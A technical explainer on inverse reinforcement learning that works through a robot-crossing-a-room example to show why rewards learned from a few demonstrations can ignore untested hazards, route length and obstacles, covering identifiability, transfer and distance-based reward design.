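# Why rewards learned from a few demonstrations can miss obstacles, route length and other untested physical constraints

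## How a reward is inferred from demonstrated trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The input is a set of demonstrations, each of which is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions of a person, animal or machine performing a task. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step so that the recorded behaviour looks like a sensible way of making the total large. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward and a computer searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it.

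People use IRL mostly because reward functions are hard to write. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed and lane changes. Both were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could write down the weights. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. In practice, engineers tweak the reward by hand until the robot behaves as intended. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that "socially acceptable" behaviour may be difficult to specify at all.

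If the demonstrations are few and none of them involved an obstacle, a hazard or a long detour, the inferred reward can favor positions closer to the goal in a straight line and contain no information about what lies in between. This happens because of how the inference works, which is explained next.

### A robot crossing a room

For example, a robot might have to cross a room whose floor is a grid of ten by ten tiles, with a door on the west side and a charging dock on the east side. A rug covers some of the tiles, and nothing else is between the door and the dock. A person drives the robot across four times by remote control, in about a dozen steps each time.

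The standard model for this is a Markov decision process. The state is the tile the robot stands on, and the actions are a step north, south, east or west. The transition dynamics determine which state follows from each state and action, including which moves are physically impossible. For example, a step into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

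Rewards usually come with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the longer the robot has to wait for them. The total, or return, is

r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the next, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

Last come the features, which are measurable properties of a state or trajectory. Give the robot two. One is closeness to the dock, which is 1 at the dock and falls towards 0 with Euclidean distance (straight-line distance, measured as if nothing stood in the way). The other is 1 on a rug tile and 0 elsewhere. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of them:

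R = w·f = w₁ × closeness + w₂ × rug

Here f is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The designer picks the features before the demonstrations, and the algorithm learns only the weights.

### The demonstrated policy must do at least as well as any other

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem as finding the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal when the transition dynamics are known. Later work starts from this formulation.

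The condition takes three steps to write. Let r be the list of rewards, one per state. Let T be a table whose rows hold the probabilities of the next state when the robot takes the demonstrated action. The value v of a state is the return the demonstrator can expect from there on, which is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the robot goes next: v = r + γTv. Solving for v gives v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. Now let U be the same kind of table for some alternative action. The demonstrated action is at least as good if Tv ≥ Uv in every state, and putting in the expression for v gives

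(T − U)(I − γT)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every alternative U.

The condition, in which only the reward r is unknown, requires the demonstrated step from every tile to lead to places worth at least as much, on average, as the places any other step leads to.

However, a reward of zero everywhere (r = 0) satisfies the inequality, because it makes the left-hand side zero. Every route then earns the robot nothing, so the person's route is as good as any other. A constant reward of 5 on every tile also satisfies it, because every tile then has the same value. Many less trivial rewards fit the same behaviour too, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that this holds even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

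To choose among rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well, Ng and Russell preferred the one that separates the demonstrated policy most sharply from the others. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate this as an optimisation problem. The program maximises the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, summed over all states, with a cap on the size of any reward and a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. They prove that above a certain penalty strength, the best solution is again r = 0.

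On a grid of 16 by 16 cells, Ng and Russell's program recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 is a perfect match in direction, and a random guess would score around 0). The optimal policy under the recovered reward agreed with the true optimal policy in 94% of states. This is a good result, but the program was given the optimal action for all 256 cells, whereas four crossings of the robot's room cover fewer than half of its hundred tiles. They also gave a third algorithm for the case they called more realistic, where only a finite set of trajectories is available.

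### Matching what the demonstrator accumulates

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without determining which reward is the right one. They define a policy's feature expectations, μ, as the discounted sum of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over the policy's trajectories. Because the reward is a sum of features weighted by w, the policy's expected return is w·μ.

So suppose the robot finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the person's. Then the two returns differ by at most

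|w·μ(robot) − w·μ(person)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(robot) − μ(person)‖ ≤ ε

for every weight vector of length 1 or less. The true weights are among those, whatever they are, so the robot does nearly as well as the person by the person's own standard.

The algorithm repeatedly looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It stops when the margin falls below ε. Abbeel and Ng state that this need not recover the true reward. Their guarantee covers only the learned policy's behaviour, and it holds only if the true reward is at least roughly a weighted sum of the listed features.

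How many demonstrations does that take? Their theorem gives a number that suffices:

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features and δ the tolerated chance of failure. With ten features, γ at 0.9, a shortfall of 1 out of a maximum return of 10, and 95% confidence, this comes to roughly 12,000 trajectories. It is a worst-case bound, and practice was far kinder. In their driving simulator a single two-minute demonstration was enough to reproduce each of five driving styles, as judged by eye. For the "nice" style the weight on collisions came out at −0.077 and the weight on the right-hand lane at +0.032. For the "nasty" style, where the demonstrator tried to hit other cars, the collision weight was +0.234. These weights make sense, though the theory promises nothing about them. It probably helped that collision was close to the top of everyone's mind in those two minutes: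 the demonstrator's car was faster than all the others on the road, and at a fixed speed the only ways to avoid the next car were to change lanes or leave the road.

### The maximum-entropy model

Many different mixtures of routes can have the same average feature counts, so feature matching alone doesn't determine which mixture to choose. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used a principle from statistics to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, among those that fit the data. Most later work builds on this method, called maximum-entropy IRL.

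Write τ (tau) for a trajectory and f(τ) for its feature counts, that is, each feature added up along the way. Write f̂ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations. Leave discounting aside and assume that each action has one certain outcome. The task is to choose a probability P(τ) for every possible trajectory so as to

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̂ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

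The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Call the multipliers on the feature constraints w and the one on the sum c. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + c = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, with R(τ) = w·f(τ).

The multipliers have become the weights of a reward function. Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all the trajectories the robot could physically take, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a trajectory through a wall has probability zero, however high its reward would be. The transition dynamics rule it out, so the reward function needs no term for the wall.

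The exponential model also allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, because it makes a clumsy crossing less probable rather than impossible. Under Ng and Russell's condition, a demonstrator who pursues several conflicting subgoals in turn can leave r = 0 as the only solution, a problem that Zhu and colleagues had to work around.

Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations, or log-likelihood, is

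L(w) = w·f̂ − log Z(w).

The first term rises when the demonstrated crossings earn more reward. The second takes something back when the other possible crossings earn more too. To climb L one needs its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The gradient of w·f̂ is f̂. The gradient of log Z is

(1/Z) Σ exp(w·f(τ)) f(τ) = Σ P(τ) f(τ),

which is the average feature counts that the current weights predict. So

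gradient of L = f̂ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the predicted ones. Where the person collects more of a feature than the model expects, its weight goes up, and where the person collects less, it goes down. At the top of the hill the two agree, which is feature matching again. L has no false summits to get stuck on, because log Z is convex in the weights.

For example, suppose that only two routes lead to the dock, and they differ only in that one crosses four rug tiles and the other none. The person takes the bare route three times and the rug route once, an average of one rug tile per trip. With a rug weight of 0, the model gives each route a probability of one half and predicts an average of two rug tiles, so the gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. A small step takes the weight to −0.1, the prediction drops to 1.6, and the gradient changes to −0.6. The weight settles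 at about −0.27, where the model gives the bare route a probability of three quarters, matching the demonstrations.

If all four crossings had stayed on the bare floor, the weight would never converge. No finite weight predicts exactly zero rug tiles, so the weight would keep decreasing for as long as the program ran. Implementers deal with this by stopping early or penalising large weights, so the size of the weight is partly their choice.

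A real room has far more than two routes. From one corner of the ten-by-ten floor to the opposite one there are 48,620 shortest paths alone. Programs avoid listing them by working backwards from the end of the trajectory, with a procedure called soft value iteration. For each state s and action a it computes

Q(s,a) = reward now + γ × V(next state), and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a),

where the sum runs over the actions. The predicted policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Running that policy forward gives the predicted feature counts. Each update of the weights therefore involves solving a planning problem, which is where most of the computing time goes.

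The assumption that each action has one certain outcome matters. Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe path to the goal and a shortcut that works half the time, where success has a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −100. Simply multiplying the formula above by the outcome probabilities treats the agent as able to secure success on the shortcut for a penalty of only log 2 (about 0.7), so the model can predict that an agent with these rewards would take it. Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this error by counting only the uncertainty in the agent's own choices, not the randomness of the environment. The two methods are equivalent when every action has one certain outcome.

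### Many rewards at once, and learned functions

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead. It starts from a prior, P(R), which says how plausible each reward was before anyone saw a demonstration, and multiplies it by how probable that reward makes the demonstrations:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

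The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The middle factor can be the same exponential model as before.

The best rug weight for the person's four crossings was −0.27, but a weight of 0, meaning complete indifference to the rug, makes those crossings 59% as probable as the best weight does. A Bayesian with a flat prior would therefore still consider indifference quite plausible. After forty crossings in the same proportions, indifference would make the crossings only about 0.5% as probable as the best weight does. The drawback of Bayesian IRL is the computation it requires. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had only shown it working in relatively simple settings such as small grids.

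Other methods replace the hand-picked features with a neural network that computes a reward from the state and action. Training still follows a gradient that raises the reward for what the demonstrator did and lowers it for the behavior that the current reward predicts. The maximum-entropy argument no longer strictly justifies this when the reward is not a weighted sum of features, though Gleave and Toyer report that it seems to work well in practice.

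The normalizing constant Z cannot be computed exactly for a robot arm, because that would mean summing over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning instead estimates Z from trajectories sampled from a policy. It weights each sample to correct for any remaining difference between that policy and the one the reward predicts, and keeps training the policy so that the correction stays small.

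Adversarial IRL gets to a similar place through a contest between two learners. A policy π produces behaviour, and a classifier tries to tell its state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The classifier has a particular form:

D(s,a) = exp g(s,a) / (exp g(s,a) + π(a|s))

D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and g is the learned function that serves as the reward. Training adjusts the policy to make the classifier fail. If training fully converges, the policy acts just like the demonstrator and D is one half everywhere. g then equals the log of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the general prospects from that state. The advantage depends on where each action leads, so g also reflects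 the layout of the training room.

### Why not simply copy the person?

Instead of inferring a reward, a program could learn directly which action the person took in each state. Abbeel and Ng compared this approach with their IRL algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Their "mimic the expert" program repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than the IRL algorithm, which came close to the expert's performance after only a few. This is evidence that learning a reward takes less data than learning a table of actions. However, the demonstrations started from cells all over the grid and the test took place on the same grid, so the result doesn't show how well either method would work in a new place.

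People mostly want a learned reward so they can use it in a setting other than the demonstrated one, which is called transfer. Abbeel and Ng wrote that the field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If someone moves the charging dock to the north wall, a copied policy still drives the robot east, but a planner can work out new steps from a reward for being close to the dock and off the rug. The same should hold for a different door or another room.

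To work in a new room, the reward weights have to rank routes that nobody demonstrated, past things the person never had to avoid, whereas in the original room they only have to reproduce crossings like the person's. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't apply to the new room, since it covers only the room in which the robot matched the person's feature counts.

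## Why an untested constraint does not show up in the learned reward

Suppose the person driving the robot also wants to keep it out of spilled water, which would ruin its motors. We add a third feature to the reward, with weight w₃, that is 1 on a wet tile and 0 elsewhere. If the person could set the weights directly, they would set w₃ well below zero. Whether maximum-entropy IRL learns a negative w₃ depends on where the water was during the demonstrations.

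### The same gradient in three rooms

The gradient for a feature's weight is the demonstrator's average count of that feature minus the count the model predicts. For simplicity, suppose each room has only two routes to the dock, each step has a fixed reward of −1, and w₃ starts at 0. The person makes four trips in each room and never drives through water.

The four demonstrated trips all take place in one dry room, where every possible trajectory has a wet-tile count of zero. The demonstrated and predicted counts are therefore both zero, and so is the gradient for w₃, the wet-tile weight. The gradient stays zero whatever value w₃ has, because w₃ is multiplied by zero in the reward of every trajectory. The four trips are exactly as probable with a weight of −1000 as with +1000, and the same would be true of forty thousand trips through the same room.

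In another room there is water in a far corner, and the route through it is ten steps longer than the direct one. The model gives that route a probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.000045, so the gradient is −0.000045. The sign is right, but a thousand updates with a step size of 0.1 would only bring the weight to about −0.0045. The person had two reasons to stay out of the corner, the water and the ten extra steps, and the extra steps explain the behaviour almost perfectly by themselves. (In a full grid there are many long routes and their probabilities add up, so the exact figure depends on how heavily the model penalises wandering.)

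If the water is instead on the shorter route, and the dry route is two steps longer, the model at w₃ = 0 assigns probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, to the robot taking the wet route. The person never takes it, so the gradient is −0.88, nearly twenty thousand times as large as with the water in the corner.

Without a penalty on large weights, the water weight would keep falling forever, as the rug weight did when nobody crossed the rug. With a small penalty, such as 0.005 × w₃² subtracted from the log-likelihood, it settles at about −5 when the water is in the way, −0.0045 when the water is in the corner, and 0 in the dry room, even though the person's opinion of water was the same in all three cases.

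The calculation for the useful room held the reward per step at −1. If the program learns that weight too, it can also attribute the detour to a preference for long routes. The first gradient update does raise the step weight, by 1.76 times the update's step size. Ruling out this explanation would require trips in which the person chose between a short and a long dry route.

A constraint is untested if it made no difference to what the demonstrator did in any of the demonstrations. The water in the far corner is untested, even though it was present throughout.

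### What the starting value decides

Where there is no gradient, the weight keeps its starting value. That value is often zero, which makes the robot indifferent to water, so it will drive through water to save a single step. A random starting value could be positive or negative. A penalty on large weights pulls w₃ back to zero from any starting value. Omitting the feature has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero.

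Bayesian IRL can show that the demonstrations leave w₃ undetermined, but it can't supply the missing information. In the dry room, every value of w₃ makes the demonstrations equally probable, so the distribution over w₃ after the demonstrations is the same as the prior (provided the prior treats the weights as independent). The choice of prior therefore determines how the robot treats water. A prior centred on −5 produces a robot that keeps out of water, and a prior centred on 0 produces one that plans its route without regard to it.

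### Walls, wet floors and long routes

The reward doesn't need to include every physical constraint. Whether it must include a particular one depends on whether the world enforces that constraint and whether the planner, the program that later works out a route from the learned reward, has an accurate model of the world.

A solid wall needs no reward term, since the transition dynamics already rule out passing through it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that the reward for an impossible step can take any value without affecting behaviour. A learned reward might therefore contain a bonus of 1000 for stepping through the wall, which is harmless as long as the planner's map includes the wall. If the map omits it, the bonus will lead the planner to send the robot straight at the wall.

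Leaving the wall out of the model during learning causes a different error. A person who walks around the wall then appears to have rejected a shorter route. If some feature marks the tiles on that route, the program applies the same gradient of −0.88 and learns to penalize harmless floor.

A vase or a wet floor does not physically stop the robot. The dynamics describe what happens next (the vase topples, the wheels slip), but only the reward can make that count against the route. If the planner's model leaves out the toppling, a penalty for breaking the vase has no effect, because the planner predicts that the vase will survive. A penalty for entering the vase's tile still works, provided the planner knows which tile that is. A planner that models slipping will avoid wet floors to the extent that slips delay the robot, but it will not avoid them to protect the motors unless the reward accounts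 for the motors.

Length and energy use add up over the whole route. The dynamics determine how many steps each route takes, but the reward has to penalize each step. Discounting does this indirectly. With γ at 0.9, a dock worth 1 is worth 0.28 at the start of a 12-step route and 0.10 at the start of a 22-step route. Discounting doesn't account for energy, so the planner will choose a short steep ramp over a longer level corridor unless the reward has a term for energy. If the planner's map lacks an obstacle, even a correct penalty per step doesn't help, because the planner counts 12 steps on a blocked route while the robot needs 22. Using straight-line distance as a feature builds a similar error into the reward itself.

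In the robot's room, the reward has to account for the water, the vase and the energy, but four uneventful crossings leave the weights for all three at their starting values.

### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

The dry room example lacked evidence, but even with complete evidence many rewards would still fit the behaviour, as under Ng and Russell's condition. Researchers call this partial identifiability. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example in which an agent that moves from A to B could be doing so because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

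The best-known source of this ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for a step from s to the next state s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted extra terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts. All routes from the same tile therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. For example, set Φ to 5 on one rug tile and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.9. Stepping onto the tile now adds 4.5 to the reward. Stepping off one step later subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the gain. Someone who printed out this reward would see a large bonus for the rug, though the robot behaves exactly as it did before.

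Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which rewards cannot be told apart under the three usual models of a demonstrator. Two of these are the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the action's value if all later actions are optimal and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator also chooses at random, but uses the soft values of the maximum-entropy model. Under both models, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ only by potential-based shaping and what Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward, and can change the reward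 for impossible outcomes in any way.

For use in the same room, this much ambiguity does no harm. Every reward in the group ranks all policies in the same order.

An optimal demonstrator, one who never makes a mistake, reveals less. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the permitted changes as follows. Pick any new value ψ(s) for each state. The new reward R₂ then only has to satisfy

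E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were already best. The other actions can fall short by any amount. In the room with water in the way, a perfect driver who goes round shows that a wet tile is worse than two extra steps. A penalty of 3 fits, and so does a penalty of 3 million. Mistakes are informative here: a driver who takes the wet route once in fifty trips gives away roughly how bad it is, if the program has the right model of mistakes.

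All these results assume that the algorithm knows the demonstrator's full policy, meaning the exact probability of every action in every state. Skalse and Abate describe their framework as a model of what learning algorithms converge to with infinite data. A full policy includes what the person would do with the robot right beside the puddle in the far corner, and from those probabilities one can calculate how bad the puddle is (up to the harmless changes above). The four crossings never put the robot beside the puddle, so they don't show what the person would do there. The theorems therefore describe the least ambiguity possible, and a few trajectories leave more.

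In the maximum-entropy model, the complete family of fitting rewards has a simple form. For a task with a fixed number of steps, Shehab and colleagues write it as

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where π is the demonstrator's policy, ν is any function of the state, and both may vary over time. Setting ν to zero leaves r = log π(a|s). So one reward that perfectly explains the driver pays the robot, for each action, the logarithm of the probability that the driver would take it. It contains no dock and no rug. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) contains a proof that this reward is good enough for comparing any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. Recovering the real reward only becomes necessary when someone changes one of them, or wants to read meaning into the numbers.

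### When the dynamics change

This ambiguity becomes a problem in a new setting. Skalse and Abate proved that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, a reward learned under any of the three models is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. They also used a distance between rewards, ranging from 0 to 1, that bounds the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong one. Two rewards that fit the demonstrator equally well can be at the maximum distance of 1 under the new dynamics, however small the difference in dynamics.

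Their example is a grid with a slippery floor. A robot that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One possible reward gives 3 for a straight move right, −3 for a straight move left, and 0 for any other move. Another gives −3 for a straight move right and 3 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves in the direction it tries, it would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

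A change of discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose the robot can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Adding γX to the reward for the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtracting X from the reward for the next step doesn't change the route's total discounted reward for an agent that discounts by γ. But if γ is 0.9 and X is 1000, the same change lowers that total by 50 for an agent that discounts by 0.95.

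These worst cases show that transfer is not guaranteed, but they do not show how often it fails. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), which studies learning from several demonstrators with unknown discount factors, gives one indication. In its toy domain, every pair of discount factors tried had a reward that reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks, with a generalisation error above 0.5. This is only one toy domain, but it suggests that failures are not limited to worst cases.

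The theorems also let the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state. A weighted sum of closeness, rug and water is far more restricted and cannot express the trick with the diagonal moves. Restricting the reward to the right features can remove much of the ambiguity from shaping and redistribution. It does not reduce the ambiguity in the dry room, where w₃ could take any value even though there were only three features.

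Demonstrators in different environments can also narrow down the possible rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that a reward can be determined up to an added constant from two agents who share it but differ in their dynamics or discount factor, under a condition on how they differ. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition as a requirement that a matrix built from the two environments have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, so a room with 100 tiles requires a rank of 199.

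*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions, to measure how different the environments need to be. Each environment has its own space of reward changes that do not affect behaviour. The smallest angle between two such spaces is always zero, and the larger the second angle is, the better the learned reward transfers to a new environment. Another theorem in that paper, which *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up, covers environments with similar dynamics. It guarantees transfer when even the largest angle is small, but only between environments that are close to each other. Demonstrations in ten dry rooms that differ only in furniture layout would therefore be poor preparation for a flooded room.

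### When the demonstrator is not as assumed

So far the demonstrator's behavior has matched the model's assumptions exactly. Real people's behavior doesn't. Skalse and Abate call this mismatch misspecification, and they also worked out which kinds the inference is robust to.

- The optimal model tolerates none. There is no other kind of demonstrator from whom a program that assumes perfect behaviour is guaranteed to learn a reward with the right optimal policies.
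- The Boltzmann model is more forgiving. The learned reward keeps the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action now and then and takes the best actions most often. To get the order of all policies right, the program can only be wrong about β.
- The maximum-causal-entropy model gets the order of all policies right only if the error is in the weight on randomness, which plays the same role as β.

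An error in β multiplies the whole reward by a positive number, so the robot's best route stays the same. For example, if the driver is clumsier than the program's β implies, the weights on water, rug and closeness all come out too small by the same factor.

Errors about the dynamics or the discount factor are much more serious. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models is robust to even arbitrarily small errors of this kind, and that the learned reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one on their scale, a distance they consider very large. The missing wall is an error about the dynamics. The discount factor may be the bigger practical worry, since programmers usually pick it by convention and nobody knows what the person's was, or whether the person discounts at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*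 (2024) extends the analysis to agents who don't discount at a constant rate.

Under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can shift the inferred reward almost as far as the scale allows. A policy estimated from a few trajectories always contains some error. But the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which describe a demonstrator who hardly cares about anything. Skalse and Abate think such demonstrators are unlikely and suggest excluding them. For a driver who clearly wants to reach the dock, this theorem is a much smaller concern than an error in the map.

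### Sets of feasible rewards

Since the data can't single out one reward, some recent work computes the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations under a given model of the demonstrator. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines this set using only the states the demonstrator can reach. For an optimal demonstrator, a reward belongs to the set if it makes the demonstrated action the best one in each of those states, regardless of which actions it makes best elsewhere.

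This puts an upper limit on the rewards of unvisited tiles but no lower limit. If an unvisited tile's reward were too high, the demonstrator would have gone there, whereas lowering it never makes the demonstrated route less attractive. The feasible set therefore includes the true penalty for the water in the corner, no penalty at all, and even a small bonus.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study how the set shrinks as data come in from several imperfect people. Each demonstrator k comes with a number εₖ, an upper limit on how far that person's return falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set, and it definitely shrinks the set if

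ε′ < α / |Z|

where ε′ is the newcomer's limit, α is the discounted share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that nobody has tried before, and |Z| is the number of pairs already visited.

Four crossings of a dozen steps visit at most 48 state-action pairs. If a fifth driver spends a quarter of the time on new pairs, ε′ has to be below 0.25/48, or about 0.005. Rewards in this framework are non-negative and add up to 1, so with 400 pairs in the room the average reward is 0.0025, and the fifth driver can fall short of optimal by about two average rewards. This standard is demanding, but the condition is only sufficient, so a less careful driver may still help. The condition also covers only pairs that someone visits, so a driver who goes round the water adds the tiles of the detour but not the wet tile. The detour can still lower the maximum reward the wet tile could have, because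 if that reward were high, going round would fall too far short of the best route.

Kim and colleagues also compare their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, whether or not it is good. They construct cases in which the maximum-entropy reward keeps a fixed error while the feasible set comes arbitrarily close to the right answer. But no matter how many people drive the robot, the feasible set always includes the reward that gives every pair in the room the same 0.0025, just as a constant reward satisfied Ng and Russell's original condition. Kim and colleagues have to add requirements to exclude that reward.

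Someone still has to choose a reward from the set, because its members "generalize differently", as Lazzati and Metelli put it, and an arbitrary choice may generalize badly. Lazzati and Metelli show that averaging over the rewards, with every reward between −1 and 1 treated as equally likely beforehand, relies on a prior that looks neutral but favours some behaviours over others before anyone has given a demonstration.

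Drawing every reward at random from the same range can still favor some policies over others. Suppose a robot can either finish at once or take a step that leaves it a choice of two final moves. If the reward for each of the four moves is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, taking the step is better about 62% of the time because the robot can then choose the better of two final moves. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that treat all policies evenly, and they give a formula for the resulting average reward. These priors still contain no information about water, so a designer who knows that water ruins motors has to include that fact explicitly.

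## Why straight-line distance can stand in for the route

The robot's closeness feature uses Euclidean distance to the dock. The person presumably cares about path distance, the length of the shortest route the robot can actually travel. In an empty room the two are equal from every point, provided the robot can drive in any direction. (On a tile floor with four-way steps, the shortest route is as long as the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between two tiles. That isn't quite the straight line, but it ignores obstacles in the same way.)

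Suppose a designer offers the program both distances as features, so that each state earns

−(a × Euclidean distance + b × path distance).

In the empty room, Euclidean distance and path distance both equal d, so the reward is −(a + b) × d, where a and b are the weights on the two distances. The demonstrations can determine a + b, but not how that total is split. If the best total is 1, then a = 1 with b = 0 fits the crossings exactly as well as a = 0 with b = 1. A penalty on squared weights splits the total evenly, because ½² + ½² is less than 1² + 0². If path distance isn't included as a feature, Euclidean distance gets all the weight.

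Designers often leave path distance out because computing it requires a map, whereas straight-line distance requires only two sets of coordinates. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), a study of simulated indoor navigation, notes that its path-distance reward needs the true map during training. *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation* (2022) calls knowledge of path distance a strong assumption outside certain simulators.

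Path distance and straight-line distance are often close in real buildings too. Savva and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, a simulator for indoor robots, measured the difficulty of a trip by dividing its path distance by its straight-line distance. When they drew start and goal positions at random in 3D reconstructions of buildings, 37% of the trips had a ratio of 1.1 or less. They discarded most of these because including them made every navigation method look better than it should. Someone who demonstrates one randomly chosen trip four times therefore has roughly a one in three chance of showing only a nearly straight path. If the four trips are chosen independently, the chance that all of them are nearly straight falls to about 2%.

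Short trips make it harder to tell straight-line distance from route length. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) found that in a U-shaped maze the two distances match locally and diverge as the route gets longer (*Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*).

### Final score, progress or penalty

How much harm Euclidean distance does depends on how the reward uses it. Write d(s) for the distance from state s to the goal.

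A final-state score depends only on where the robot ends up, so the whole trajectory earns −d(s_T), where s_T is the last state. Two robots that finish at the dock get the same score, even if one drove 12 m and the other 40 m. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this in a maze task by splitting the reward in two. Half depends on how close the final cell is to the goal, measured by path distance. The other half is for reaching the goal, multiplied by the shortest possible length divided by the length taken. If the shortest route has 12 steps, a 12-step solution earns 1 and a 40-step solution earns 0.65.

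A progress reward pays d(s) − d(s′) for a step from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory this adds up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T,

because every distance in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This is a telescoping sum. From a start 10 m away, a 12 m route and a 40 m route both earn 10, provided there is no discounting. Switching to path distance doesn't change that. If the shortest route is 12 m long, both routes now earn 12.

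The reward therefore needs a separate term for route length. Savva and colleagues rewarded progress in path distance and subtracted 0.01 per action. A forward action in their simulator covers 0.25 m, so the 12 m route loses 0.48 and the 40 m route loses 1.60, ignoring turns. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* subtracts only 0.0001 per action, which leaves a gap of about 0.01 between the two routes. *DD-PPO* (2019), which trained agents on billions of frames in the same simulator, also multiplies the bonus for arriving by the shortest route length divided by the length travelled. With a bonus of 2.5 and a shortest route of 12 m, taking the 40 m route reduces the bonus to 0.75.

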